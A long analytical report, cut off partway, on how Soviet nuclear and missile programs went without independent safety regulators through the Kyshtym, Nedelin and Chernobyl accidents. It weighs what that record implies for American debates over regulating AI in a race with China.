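# Soviet nuclear and space accidents without independent safety regulators, and what they imply about China and AI rules

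## Who was responsible for safety in the Soviet nuclear and rocket programs

From 1945 until its collapse in 1991, the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, nuclear power plants and long-range missiles through ministries and design bureaus that largely judged the safety of their own work. All three programs had major accidents. On 29 September 1957, a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the southern Urals, and contaminated a long strip of land downwind (the Kyshtym accident, named after a nearby town). On 24 October 1960, the R-16, a new intercontinental missile, exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur in Kazakhstan and killed dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, after whom the catastrophe is named. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test and spread radioactive material across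 Europe.

No safety body outside the program stopped the work in any of these cases. What did the Soviet Union lose, in lives, in money and in its contest with the United States, because it lacked an effective one? The answer may bear on a current dispute about artificial intelligence. Opponents of binding AI rules, above all in the United States, often make the race argument, that such rules would slow domestic developers while a less constrained China took the lead. The Soviet Union was the rival in an earlier race and had few outside checks on safety, so its record is some evidence on whether a country gains by doing without them. Weighing that evidence requires knowing who supervised what.

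### What counts as an independent regulator

An independent regulator is a safety body outside the organization that runs an activity, with its own experts and the legal power to stop the work. A binding rule is a safety requirement that has legal force and is enforced in practice. Self-supervision means that the ministry or agency running a program also checks the program's safety.

This report defines a regulator using criteria from *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003; Russian edition, *Независимость принятия регулирующих решений*, 2014), by INSAG, the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under these criteria, a regulator must write the safety regulations, check that operators comply, and make them correct any deviations. Four conditions make this possible.

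The IAEA group says a regulator must be separate from any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy, because otherwise interests that conflict with safety will put pressure on its decisions. This holds whether the supervised organization is public or private, so the test can be applied to the Soviet Union, where the state owned everything. A Soviet regulator could be part of the state, but it had to be separate from the ministry whose reactors it inspected. The group also concedes that every regulator is bound by national law and the national budget, and it likens a good one to a court more than to an executive agency.

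A regulator needs its own expertise. The group counts weak competence among the internal threats to independence because a regulator that cannot judge for itself whether a design is safe has no scientific basis for holding its position when somebody powerful disagrees. A regulator also needs adequate and stable funding, preferably established in law, and enforcement powers, the strongest of which is the power to order work to stop.

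These criteria are newer than the accidents, and the United States did not fully meet them in the 1950s and 1960s either, because one agency both promoted and licensed American civilian nuclear power until 1975. Applying them here does not imply that Soviet officials ignored a norm everyone else observed. INSAG-7, the 1992 report in which the IAEA's advisory group revised its first account of the Chernobyl accident, had already applied much the same criteria. It reasoned that pressure to meet production goals is inevitable, so safety requires a regulatory regime that is independent, properly resourced, backed by the government and able to enforce its rules. It concluded that the Soviet Union had no such regime in 1986.

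### Who ran the nuclear program

The Soviet nuclear program began as a weapons program and continued to be administered like one. According to a survey of the Russian industry in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the First Main Directorate ran the program from 1945 to 1953. The directorate reported directly to the Council of Ministers (the Soviet government), and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, held political control. After Stalin's death the work passed to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, or Minsredmash, whose name concealed its nuclear work.

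Minsredmash designed and made nuclear weapons, produced the plutonium and enriched uranium for them, and designed the country's reactors. Mayak belonged to it. Nikolai Shteynberg, a former chief engineer of Chernobyl who later led the Soviet regulator's inquiry into the accident, told Nuclear Engineering International that the ministry was a gigantic complex of research institutes, design bureaus, construction firms and factories, with its own cities that people needed special permission to enter. He said most Soviet Nobel laureates worked for its institutes. He called its achievements unique, but blamed its "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition" for a self-confidence that turned into arrogance.

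Shteynberg is not a neutral witness, because the ministry's institutes had designed the Chernobyl reactor and Soviet officials had blamed plant staff for its explosion. But his judgement is not simply a grudge, since he also credits Minsredmash specialists with most of the important research into what went wrong. The ministry had plenty of people who understood the danger. Efim Slavsky, a former chief engineer of Mayak, led it for 29 years, from July 1957, two months before the waste tank exploded, to November 1986, seven months after Chernobyl.

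Minsredmash shared responsibility for civilian nuclear power with the Ministry of Energy and Electrification (the Ministry of Energy). A decree of 29 September 1966 approved 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, including 8 gigawatts from the RBMK, the graphite-moderated, water-cooled reactor type later used at Chernobyl. According to a report by Shteynberg's commission, reprinted in INSAG-7, Minsredmash was responsible for the reactor design and the research behind it, the working drawings, the scientific direction of each start-up, and making and reprocessing the fuel. The Ministry of Energy was responsible for the overall design of the plants, their construction and their operation.

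The people who ran a power reactor and the people who understood its physics worked for different ministries, and the operators relied on the designers to know what the reactor could do. The two ministries were poorly placed to check each other, because both had a share in the same construction plan and neither was a safety body. Other agencies had smaller roles, with the State Committee for the Utilization of Atomic Energy directing research on civilian reactor types and the State Committee for Hydrometeorology monitoring radiation in the environment.

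### Who checked nuclear safety, 1946 to 1983

Rostekhnadzor's *History*, a chronology by the present Russian regulator, gives the official sequence of supervisory bodies. It lists dates with little comment, but the parent organization of each body is usually clear.

| Date | Who checked | Where the checkers sat |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | State Service of Radiation Safety Control | Laboratory No. 2, which designed the first Soviet reactor |
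| 1958 | A research laboratory at Obninsk and a nuclear safety unit in Moscow | The Physics and Power Institute and the Institute of Atomic Energy, both developers of reactors |
| 1963–70 | A boiler and gas inspectorate, a health directorate and the Obninsk institute, for nuclear power plants | Minsredmash, the Ministry of Health, and the institute itself |
| 1970 | Three bodies, under a decree of 22 October | The Ministry of Health, the general industrial inspectorate, and Minsredmash |
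| 1972 | Special inspectorate for nuclear safety | Minsredmash |
| July 1983 | Gosatomenergonadzor, a state committee for nuclear safety supervision | Outside Minsredmash |

For the first quarter of a century, nuclear safety was mostly a specialty inside the institutes that built reactors. Its specialists could be capable. Boris Dubovsky, who had helped start up the early graphite reactors, earned a reputation at Minsredmash for pioneering the systematic analysis of nuclear safety, and Shteynberg's commission relied on his advice decades later. But a safety unit inside an institute lacked the standing to do more than advise the managers whose projects it examined, because it worked for them.

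The Ministry of Health was a partial exception. In 1946 the government put it in charge of radiation protection for the nuclear program, and Deputy Minister Avetik Burnazyan set up special departments to do the work. The ministry's Third Main Directorate grew out of this work and ran the medical service in Mayak's closed city, so Minsredmash did admit people from another ministry to its sites. They measured doses, treated workers and set sanitary norms, but they were not responsible for matters such as how waste tanks were cooled or control rods were designed.

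The decree of 1970 divided oversight of nuclear plants and research reactors among the health directorate, the general industrial inspectorate (Gosgortechnadzor) and Minsredmash, which at first reading looks like outside supervision. Boris Semenov, a Soviet engineer who had worked at the Obninsk plant and become a deputy director general of the IAEA, described three branches of state supervision to foreign readers in his 1983 article *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union*. Gosgortechnadzor checked engineering safety, the State Sanitary Inspection radiation safety, and a State Nuclear Safety Inspection nuclear safety. The article, which Semenov presented as a personal view, did not mention that the nuclear safety inspection was the 1972 inspectorate inside Minsredmash.

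The omitted branch, nuclear safety, is the most important. Nuclear safety in this sense means control of the chain reaction, including whether a reactor can run out of control, how staff refuel it, and how they store and move fuel without starting a reaction by accident. Outside bodies oversaw the pipes, pressure vessels and radiation doses, which inspectors could check with skills from ordinary industry and medicine. The ministry kept oversight of the reactor physics. The nuclear safety inspectorate probably met the IAEA's criterion for expertise, but it completely failed the one for separation.

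Written rules also came late. According to Semenov, the general safety regulations for nuclear power plants took force in 1973 and the more specific nuclear safety regulations in 1975. The first large RBMK, near Leningrad, started up in 1973, so its designers had finished most of their work before the general regulations applied. The regulations mostly stated what a design had to achieve and left the method to the designers. Such rules can work well if someone other than the designer decides whether the design complies. INSAG-7 found that Soviet regulations contained many sound requirements that nobody enforced, so those requirements do not meet the definition of a binding rule.

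Gosatomenergonadzor, founded on 19 July 1983, was the first Soviet nuclear safety body to take reactor safety out of Minsredmash's hands. The advisory group judged that it did not function as an independent part of the safety system before Chernobyl. One reason may be a lack of expertise. SEC NRS's *About centre* dates the creation of the regulator's technical centre to an order of 12 May 1987, so the committee supervised reactors for almost four years without such a centre. The same page dates the committee itself to a government resolution of February 1987 rather than to 1983. The resolution's title refers to improving supervision, so it more likely reorganized the existing committee than created a new one.

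All of this concerns power plants and research reactors. Whether any outside inspector could examine Mayak is a separate question. The Soviet government had created a general inspectorate, Gosgortechnadzor, in June 1954 to supervise safety in industry and mining, and it still existed at the time of the Mayak explosion. The government abolished the central body in April 1958, seven months after the accident, and left supervision to committees in the individual republics until it restored the central body in January 1966.

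No direct evidence shows whether Gosgortechnadzor's inspectors ever entered Mayak between 1954 and 1957, but indirect evidence suggests that they did not, or had no authority there. Ordinary industrial inspection centered on boilers, yet according to Rostekhnadzor, Minsredmash used its own boiler inspectorate in the 1960s even at nuclear power plants, which were far less secret than a plutonium factory. If the ministry kept outsiders away from civilian boilers, it is unlikely to have let them inspect the tanks at Mayak. Shteynberg's remark about immunity also supports this conclusion.

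In February 1992 the new Russian state gave its nuclear regulator control over military as well as peaceful activities, according to a declaration quoted in Temple (1994), *Regulation of Nuclear Waste and Reactor Safety*. The regulator met military opposition, and in October 1994 the government handed responsibility for military sites back to the ministries that ran them. The survey in Nuclear Engineering International concluded that nobody then inspected those sites independently. An independent inspector could not keep access to the weapons complex in the 1990s, even after Chernobyl and with a presidential mandate, so one is unlikely to have had it under Khrushchev.

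### Who ran and checked missile tests

The missile program had a different structure because its customer was the armed forces. Design bureaus developed the missiles, each under a chief designer with great personal authority. Sergei Korolev's bureau near Moscow developed the R-7, which launched Sputnik in 1957, and Mikhail Yangel's bureau in Dnepropetrovsk developed the R-16. In 1960 the bureaus answered to the State Committee for Defence Technology, which ran the missile industry. Above the committee, a Military-Industrial Commission coordinated weapons work. The Strategic Missile Forces, a separate armed service from December 1959, would operate the missiles, and their soldiers did much of the work at the Baikonur test range.

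The government brought these parties together for a series of launches by appointing a State Commission, a temporary body that directed the testing of one missile or spacecraft. Its members included senior officers, managers from the missile industry, and the designers of the rocket, its engines and its guidance system. The commission heard reports on readiness, set the launch date, decided what to do about faults on the pad, and at the end recommended whether to take the missile into service. Its chairman could come from the military or the defence industry. Vasily Ryabikov, a defence industry official, chaired the commission for the R-7. Nedelin, the first commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, chaired the one for the R-16, with Yangel as its technical head.

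By the IAEA's criteria, a State Commission had ample expertise and could stop work, but it was not separate from the program it supervised. Nobody in the country knew more about the rocket, and the commission could postpone a launch or send the missile back to the assembly building. In October 1960 its chairman commanded the service waiting for the missile, and its main technical authority was the missile's designer. On a State Commission, the most senior people supervised their own work, which made it better informed than a ministry's in-house inspectorate and also harder for anyone junior to contradict.

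As a further check, the armed forces stationed military representatives at design bureaus and plants, where they examined hardware and could refuse to accept it. They were not part of the manufacturer, and a conscientious officer could hold up a delivery. But they worked for the customer, and their job was to make sure missiles performed to specification. Protecting launch crews during a test was at best a by-product. When the armed forces themselves were in a hurry, the representatives had no separate authority to appeal to.

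No body outside the armed forces and the missile industry is known to have supervised test launches. Rostekhnadzor's chronology of Russian safety supervision runs from Peter the Great's mining college of 1719 through mines, boilers, electric power and reactors, and has no entry for rockets. This is weak evidence, since a civilian agency would be unlikely to count a military inspectorate as an ancestor. The way tests ran is better evidence, because the designers reported, the State Commission decided, and no known step required an outsider's consent. The republican committees that had inherited industrial inspection in 1958 were in no position to demand that their consent be required at a secret range under Moscow's command. A classified inspection office could still have escaped notice, so the finding is less certain for missiles than for power reactors, where the regulator's successor has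 published the sequence of supervisory bodies.

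## Three views of what the accidents show

Most people accept that the Soviet nuclear and missile programs largely supervised themselves, but they disagree about how much this harmed the country and why the programs were run this way. Some hold that the lack of a regulator did the Soviet Union great harm, and conclude that safety rules don't put a state at a disadvantage against its rivals (the harm view). Others could answer that the Soviet Union withstood its losses and kept pace with the United States, so a rival with lax rules remains dangerous (the endurance view). Many writers on Chernobyl blame one-party rule, secrecy and production targets, which they think also explain why the country had no effective regulator (the symptom view).

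### The cost view

The cost view depends first on showing that an outside check would have prevented an accident. The best support comes from INSAG-7, an advisory group's report that the IAEA published as *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). It concludes that RBMK reactors should have received far more independent technical review, which would surely have exposed the design flaws. Together with a requirement for independent approval of changes, such a review would have "gone a long way towards averting the accident altogether". This can't be tested, but the group had a specific reason for confidence. Engineers had already seen signs of the reactor's main defects, at a plant near Leningrad in 1975 and at Ignalina in Lithuania in 1983, so a regulator would only have had to act on what people in the program knew.

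Nikolai Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the program itself did not act because economics "always came out on top" when it conflicted with safety. The designers knew before the first RBMK started up that steam forming in the core could speed up the chain reaction, and they "did practically nothing" about it. According to his commission's report, the designers accepted the defect because they wanted to get more energy out of each load of fuel.

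Another part of this argument is that safety would have been cheap compared with the accident. Soviet engineers began upgrading the remaining RBMKs within weeks of the explosion. According to the IAEA group, they added neutron absorbers to the cores, used more highly enriched fuel to compensate, replaced the control rods, and cut the time the rods took to enter the core from 18 seconds to 12. Soviet industry seems to have been capable of all these changes a few years earlier.

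These expenses were modest compared with the cost of the accident. Paul Josephson, a historian of Soviet science, put the cost of dealing with its effects at $700 billion in *Chernobyl and the price of nuclear hubris*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay for the fortieth anniversary. He also recalled Mikhail Gorbachev's later claim that Chernobyl caused the collapse of the Soviet Union. The $700 billion is a poor measure of what the Soviet state paid, because it includes losses from farmland and factories that have stood idle since, and the Soviet Union ended five years after the explosion.

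The IAEA group was writing about safety, not rivalry, and a country can suffer badly from an accident without losing a race. Writers on AI connect safety to competition. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on military uses of AI, says that American nuclear researchers devised the first risk-analysis frameworks at the height of the Cold War, while the United States kept its edge in the arms race. The paper argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots, should meet the risk thresholds that already apply to defense equipment. Its example shows that a country can analyze risks and still keep its lead, but is weaker evidence that the analysis helped produce the lead. Risk analysis is also different from outside regulation, which the American weapons program lacked too.

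The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a more direct argument in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), warning that a single large AI disaster could "undermine public trust, stall innovation, and leave the United States trailing global competitors". The fuller version on Just Security, a website about national security law, adds that a slowdown after an incident could let China "leapfrog the United States". Its evidence is the history of nuclear power. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 coincided with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and after Chernobyl countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants.

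These figures are good evidence that an accident can set back an industry, although high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged reactor building in those years. They are much weaker evidence that an accident makes a country fall behind its rivals, because the declines were worldwide. An American AI disaster would leave the United States trailing only if China did not slow down too. Three Mile Island is also an awkward example for anyone who wants an independent regulator, since it happened four years after the United States had separated the licensing of reactors from their promotion. The think tank's article defends the government's AI Safety Institute against cuts, but it warns against "heavy-handed regulations" and does not ask for binding rules in general.

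Other people in Washington reach the cost view's conclusion without appealing to history. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats from AI "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), a news summary, describes a stronger claim that regulation would slow China too, because China's advances depend closely on the pace of US progress. If so, American rules need not shrink the American lead, whether or not an accident happens.

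### The endurance view

The endurance view matters because it would support the race argument, which Amber Phillips of the Washington Post called "the main argument against regulation" in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (September 2026). The argument's most prominent advocates are American officials. In July 2025 President Donald Trump released an AI Action Plan at a summit called "Winning the AI Race" and described America as "the country that started the AI race", according to The Nation (2025), a magazine that opposes the plan. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", warned that the United States could lose its lead over China through overregulation. He put that lead at only six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

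The argument was tested that September, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed publicly. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China, adding, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reported that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and that he thought winning would itself help with the risks. Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

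Together, these remarks make a serious argument. The American lead is short, rules slow down whoever obeys them, and China will not accept the same constraints. Whoever finishes first gains an advantage the loser can never make up, and if the winner is the United States, it can use its position to make the technology safer. Someone who accepts this can agree that a particular rule would prevent accidents and still oppose it, because the rule might harm the country more than the accidents would.

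It is less clear how much regulation the argument excludes. Johnson was rejecting a moratorium, which would stop development, and in the same remarks he said "I think you need independent auditors". He did not say what powers they should have, and an auditor who can only write reports would not be an independent regulator. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they make but also to stay ahead of China. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and the Chinese experts it quotes think both American camps want to contain China.

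The companies did not make the race argument in this dispute. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, Straits Times, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, while Trump and his allies called their concerns overblown or self-serving. The race argument has also reached nuclear safety. AI companies want more electricity quickly, and AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects that governments are reducing the independence of nuclear regulators in the name of "a purported AI arms race". The institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites Trump's May 2025 order to reform the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

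None of these officials appealed to the Soviet accidents in the remarks quoted here, so the argument from the Soviet record is a reconstruction. Its first point would be that the programs survived. Mayak went on making plutonium after 1957. The R-16 flew within months of the launch-pad explosion, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth less than six months after it, on a rocket from a different design bureau. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Even at Chernobyl, the surviving reactors were restarted, with Shteynberg in charge. The people who bore most of the harm could not vote the government out or take it to court, so the leadership could largely decide for itself what losses to accept.

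The reconstruction also assumes that weak supervision let the Soviet Union move faster, and Shteynberg provides some evidence that it did. The Soviet Union wanted to expand nuclear power quickly because doing so would free Siberian oil and gas for export. Its factories could not mass-produce the large steel vessels that pressurized-water reactors require, but they could easily make parts for the RBMK.

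Documents his commission collected support this. Planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds. In 1968 the two responsible ministries chose a gas-cooled design, but in June 1969 they switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to get. A regulator able to reject a reactor for breaking the safety rules would probably have delayed this program. The first large RBMK had been running for more than twelve years when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. If a race is as close as Sacks says, harm from skipping regulation that takes twelve years to appear may come too late to affect the result.

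This is the best argument for the endurance view, but it is not enough to establish the race argument. A state can survive its accidents without having gained from the carelessness that led to them. Minsredmash's money and scientists could explain its successes even if lax supervision contributed nothing. The evidence about the RBMK concerns electricity, while in the missile program the 1960 explosion killed specialists and destroyed a launch pad that the program needed, so carelessness there caused delays as well as deaths. The Soviet Union also did not keep pace everywhere. It never put a cosmonaut on the Moon, which American astronauts reached in 1969.

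The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a different reply in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026) to people who say the United States should not regulate AI unless China does. He grants that they have an important point but thinks they fail to distinguish between kinds of regulation. Nobody would wait for China to pass a clean air law before passing one at home, because the law reduces domestic harm whatever China does. The same reasoning applies to the 1957 explosion. Its fallout landed on Soviet villages, so preventing it would have benefited the Soviet Union regardless of American policy. This does not settle how much speed a country should give up, since a rule that prevents harm at home can still make the country fall behind others.

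The analysts Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley come closest to an argument linking the Soviet record to a dangerous, careless China. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, however, Kelley likens China to the Soviet Union and calls it "a hotbed for AI catastrophe" because she fears the accident itself.

### The symptom view

INSAG-7 is evidence for both this view and the cost view. The IAEA group concluded that the accident "flowed from deficient safety culture", meaning that safety did not come first in people's attitudes and working habits. It found this deficiency in the organizations that designed, operated and regulated Soviet reactors. If the existing regulators had this fault, a new one might have had it too.

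The approval of the Chernobyl design suggests as much. Soviet regulations required designers to list every departure from the nuclear safety rules in a plant's safety report. Shteynberg's commission found no such list in the report for Chernobyl's third and fourth units, although the design broke several of the rules. Three supervisory bodies still approved the report in the first half of 1975. Two of them, the industrial inspectorate and the health inspectorate, were outside Minsredmash, but neither oversaw the reactor physics. Being outside the ministry was therefore not enough, but the case does not show that an outside body with its own reactor physicists would also have approved the report.

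Writers on Chernobyl stress secrecy more than any other cause. According to the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl*, the organizations that developed the RBMK also worked on nuclear weapons and brought "the same extreme level of secrecy" to power reactors. In *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, lists the lack of independent oversight among the causes but puts "excessive secrecy" "above all". His list combines the cost view with the symptom view. The two are partly compatible, since secrecy could have done its damage by keeping outsiders from learning enough to object.

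Others blame the political system more broadly. *40 Years Later, Chernobyl Remains a Lesson in the Unthinkable* (QOSHE, 2026), a newspaper column for the anniversary, includes "the plodding ineptitude of repressive regimes" among the culprits. Drexel and Kelley wrote of "authoritarian crisis bungling" in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023).

Shteynberg's own inquiry began in 1990 on a formal order from the regulator, but the institutes that had designed the RBMK refused to hand over the data the reactor's instruments had recorded. The commission got its evidence because the deputy chairman of the Supreme Court opened the files of the criminal case. Georgiy Kopchinsky, a senior official at the Council of Ministers, also asked managers not to obstruct the work. Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that such help was vital in a country that ran on informal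 relationships. An inspector who needed these favors in 1990, when censorship had loosened, would have had little chance against the same institutes in 1975.

However, the inquiry succeeded while the Soviet Union still existed. Before the commission started work, Alexander Yadrikhinsky, an inspector at the regulator, had already identified the designers' violations of the safety rules. Capable people inside a regulator could therefore accomplish something under the Soviet system, at least in its last years. The regulator gained expertise in the same years that politics became more open, so the episode cannot show which change mattered more.

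Historians offer only limited support for a purely political explanation. Josephson blames reactors built without containment, a design that was unstable at low power, components standardized too early to save money, and "the hubris of believing in the infallibility of technology". None of these is peculiar to one-party rule. Josephson says in Engelsberg Ideas that hubris still pervades the nuclear industry, including its American and French branches, and criticizes the Trump administration for cutting safety oversight. In *Producing Power* (2015), Sonja Schmid, a historian of the Soviet nuclear industry, more cautiously treats explanations based on the operators, the reactor design and the Soviet economic system as competing accounts, each with its own assumptions about how to manage a dangerous technology, and does not choose one as definitive.

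The sociologist Charles Perrow would have blamed the technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are prone to disaster because their parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand, and because a failure in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Such a system will occasionally have a serious accident whoever runs it, and extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding interactions. If Perrow is right, neither a strong regulator nor a free press would have removed the danger. The remedy would be to abandon such systems or build simpler ones that give people time to react.

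Chernobyl fits this description in part. The operators pressed the button that should have shut the reactor down, but the descending rods raised its power. A column in the Greek newspaper To Vima, which draws lessons from Chernobyl for AI, similarly says of the pressure on the power grid, the delayed test and the rigid hierarchy: "None of these factors alone caused the disaster." But engineers had observed the rod effect three years before the accident, so the interaction could have been foreseen. The earlier accidents were simpler. In 1957, waste in a tank overheated after its cooling failed, and in 1960, crews worked on a missile with its propellants on board.

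If the symptom view is right and the political system caused the accidents, a country with courts, elections and a free press cannot infer from them either that it needs an AI regulator or that it would be safe without one.

### Where the views part, and what to ask of each accident

The disagreements come down to four points:

- The cost and endurance views part over whether a regulator would have slowed the Soviet programs by more than the accidents did.
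- They also part over what to count, since deaths, illness and ruined land weigh heavily in the cost view even where they did not weaken the state against its rival.
- The endurance view gives little weight to losses that arrive decades later, while the cost view counts them in full.
- The symptom view parts from the cost view over whether a regulator with legal powers could have used them in a one-party state.

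The accidents bear on these points only if the same questions go to each of them.

If no written rule covered the danger behind an accident, an inspector would have had nothing to enforce, and the people who wrote the regulations had left the gap. If the program ignored an existing rule, more rules of the same kind would not have helped.

**Could anyone outside the program stop the work?** The person must have been able to halt it against the wishes of the people running it, so advice, approval on paper or a right to inspect is not enough. The cost view remains possible if nobody had this power. If somebody had the legal power and did not use it, the symptom view gains support, because something else kept that person from acting.

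An inspector with the power to stop a reactor would still have let it run if they had not heard of its defect or could not judge how serious it was. The IAEA group found that operators at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the 1975 accident near Leningrad. It also found that the designers, operators and regulators who did receive warnings about the RBMK did not fully understand them and essentially ignored them.

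## The 1957 waste tank explosion at Mayak

The tank that exploded at Mayak contained waste from making plutonium. The plant irradiated uranium in reactors, dissolved it in nitric acid and separated out the plutonium. This left a liquid full of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms. In its first years Mayak poured much of this liquid into the Techa, a small river where villagers downstream fished, washed and drew their drinking water.

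Сойфер, Дегтева and colleagues, in *Радиационные аварии на Южном Урале (1949-1967 гг.) и их последствия*, put the total discharged between 1949 and 1956 at 2.75 million curies, about 95 percent of it between March 1950 and November 1951. (A curie is the quantity of radioactive material in which 37 billion atoms decay every second.) Nobody told the villagers about the discharges. Some came from older waste tanks that overflowed or leaked into their own cooling water, which the plant did not establish until the autumn of 1951.

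That summer a team under the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov had measured the radiation at Metlino, the nearest village. An hour at the worst spots on the riverbank gave a person a third of the annual limit that Soviet norms later set for nuclear workers. In September the plant began sending the waste to Lake Karachay, which has no outlet, and in 1953 it opened an underground store of stainless-steel tanks. The tanks were an improvement on dumping waste in the river, and they also served production. According to *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993), the plant held the liquid in them for about a year so that it lost some of its radioactivity, then treated it again to extract more plutonium and uranium.

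### How the tank dried out and exploded

The store was a concrete trench with walls 1.5 meters thick. Each tank in it could hold 300 cubic meters, and cooling water flowed through the gap between the tank and the trench wall.

The waste needed cooling because its fission products kept decaying and heating the liquid around them, and operators could not stop the decay. Tank 14, the one that exploded, contained about 20 million curies. The published mix of isotopes implies that this produced very roughly 80 kilowatts of heat, as much as 40 electric kettles running day and night. Without cooling, the liquid would warm up, boil and eventually evaporate.

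While there was water in the tank, it held the temperature near the boiling point and kept the salts in the waste dissolved. These were mainly sodium nitrate, left over from the nitric acid, and sodium acetate, from the chemicals that Mayak used to separate plutonium. Nitrate gives off oxygen when it gets hot, and acetate is a carbon compound that burns in oxygen. Gunpowder works the same way, with a nitrate supplying the oxygen and charcoal the fuel. Once the water was gone, tank 14 contained a dry mixture of fuel and oxidizer with its own source of heat, and it warmed to between 330 and 350 °C.

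Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, heated mixtures of nitrate and acetate in samples of about a tenth of a gram. With roughly four molecules of nitrate to one of acetate, a fast reaction began at 385 °C and released 620 kilojoules per kilogram, about a seventh of the energy of TNT. At nearly fifteen to one, the reaction was slow and released only 83 kilojoules per kilogram. So the danger depended heavily on the proportions, and the plant's staff would have had to know them before they could call a dry tank safe.

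In the laboratory, the reaction started at a slightly higher temperature than the tank is thought to have reached. One explanation, which Kabakchi and colleagues repeat from earlier accounts, is that a spark from a faulty measuring instrument set off the salts. Another is that many tons of salt can undergo a runaway reaction at a lower temperature than a small laboratory sample because they lose heat more slowly. Both explanations require the salts to have dried out first.

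The tank exploded at 4:20 in the afternoon on Sunday, 29 September 1957. The blast threw its concrete lid 25 meters and damaged two neighboring tanks. *The 1957 Kyshtym disaster* (Naseer, 2023) reports that the lid weighed 160 tons and that a brick wall 200 meters away collapsed. Cochran and colleagues and Naseer put the force at 70 to 100 tons of TNT, while Kabakchi and colleagues calculated 2.4 to 4.1 tons for 30 tons of dry salt and cited another estimate of 5 to 10. At the energy Kabakchi and colleagues measured, even 80 tons of salt would have released the equivalent of only about 11 tons of TNT, so a blast of 70 to 100 tons would require a more energetic mixture than any they tested.

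### When the cooling failed

The date of the cooling failure determines how long anyone had to notice it before the tank exploded. An inspector could have done far more about a fault that lasted a year than about one that led to an explosion the same day.

The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007) dates the cooling failure to the day of the explosion, which can't be right if the heat estimate is even roughly correct. At 80 kilowatts, boiling off 60 tons of water takes about three weeks, and emptying a full 300-cubic-meter tank takes about three months. Heat escaping through the walls would lengthen these times, while the stronger radioactivity earlier in the year would shorten them somewhat. *The causes and consequences of the nuclear disaster* (Ondrejcsik and Vass, 2025) dates the failure to September, which is possible only if the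 tank held fairly little water by then.

The two most detailed accounts go back to what Soviet officials and specialists disclosed in 1989 and 1990, and both describe a longer decline. According to Kabakchi and colleagues, in 1956 the plant shut off a faulty heat exchanger whose design did not allow repair. Plant specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling, and nobody tried to restore the cooling for more than a year.

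Cochran and colleagues, drawing on a 1990 article in a Soviet science magazine, describe a chain of smaller failures. Some of the monitoring instruments broke, and radiation in the trench was too intense for anyone to repair them. As liquid evaporated from the tanks, they rose in the cooling water around them and broke the seals on the waste pipes, so waste leaked into the water. The plant lacked the capacity to treat that water as well, so it cooled the tanks only periodically. Cooling failed altogether in a tank that nobody could monitor, and the waste dried.

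Johnston's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*, an entry in a privately compiled database, adds that the plant kept adding waste to the uncooled tank until 10 April 1957. The database is a weaker source than the others, but this detail would explain how the tank could have lost cooling in 1956 and not exploded until September 1957. Without any cooling, it should have boiled dry well before then, unless it lost a lot of heat to its surroundings. Fresh liquid would have kept it wet until April, and it could then have dried out over the summer.

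The accounts agree that the plant itself decided to reduce the cooling, that the instruments for temperature and liquid level were broken or unreliable, and that the waste took weeks or longer to dry out. It is still unclear whether the cooling had been off since 1956, but the evidence fits that longer period better than a failure in September 1957.

### How much escaped, and how to read the units

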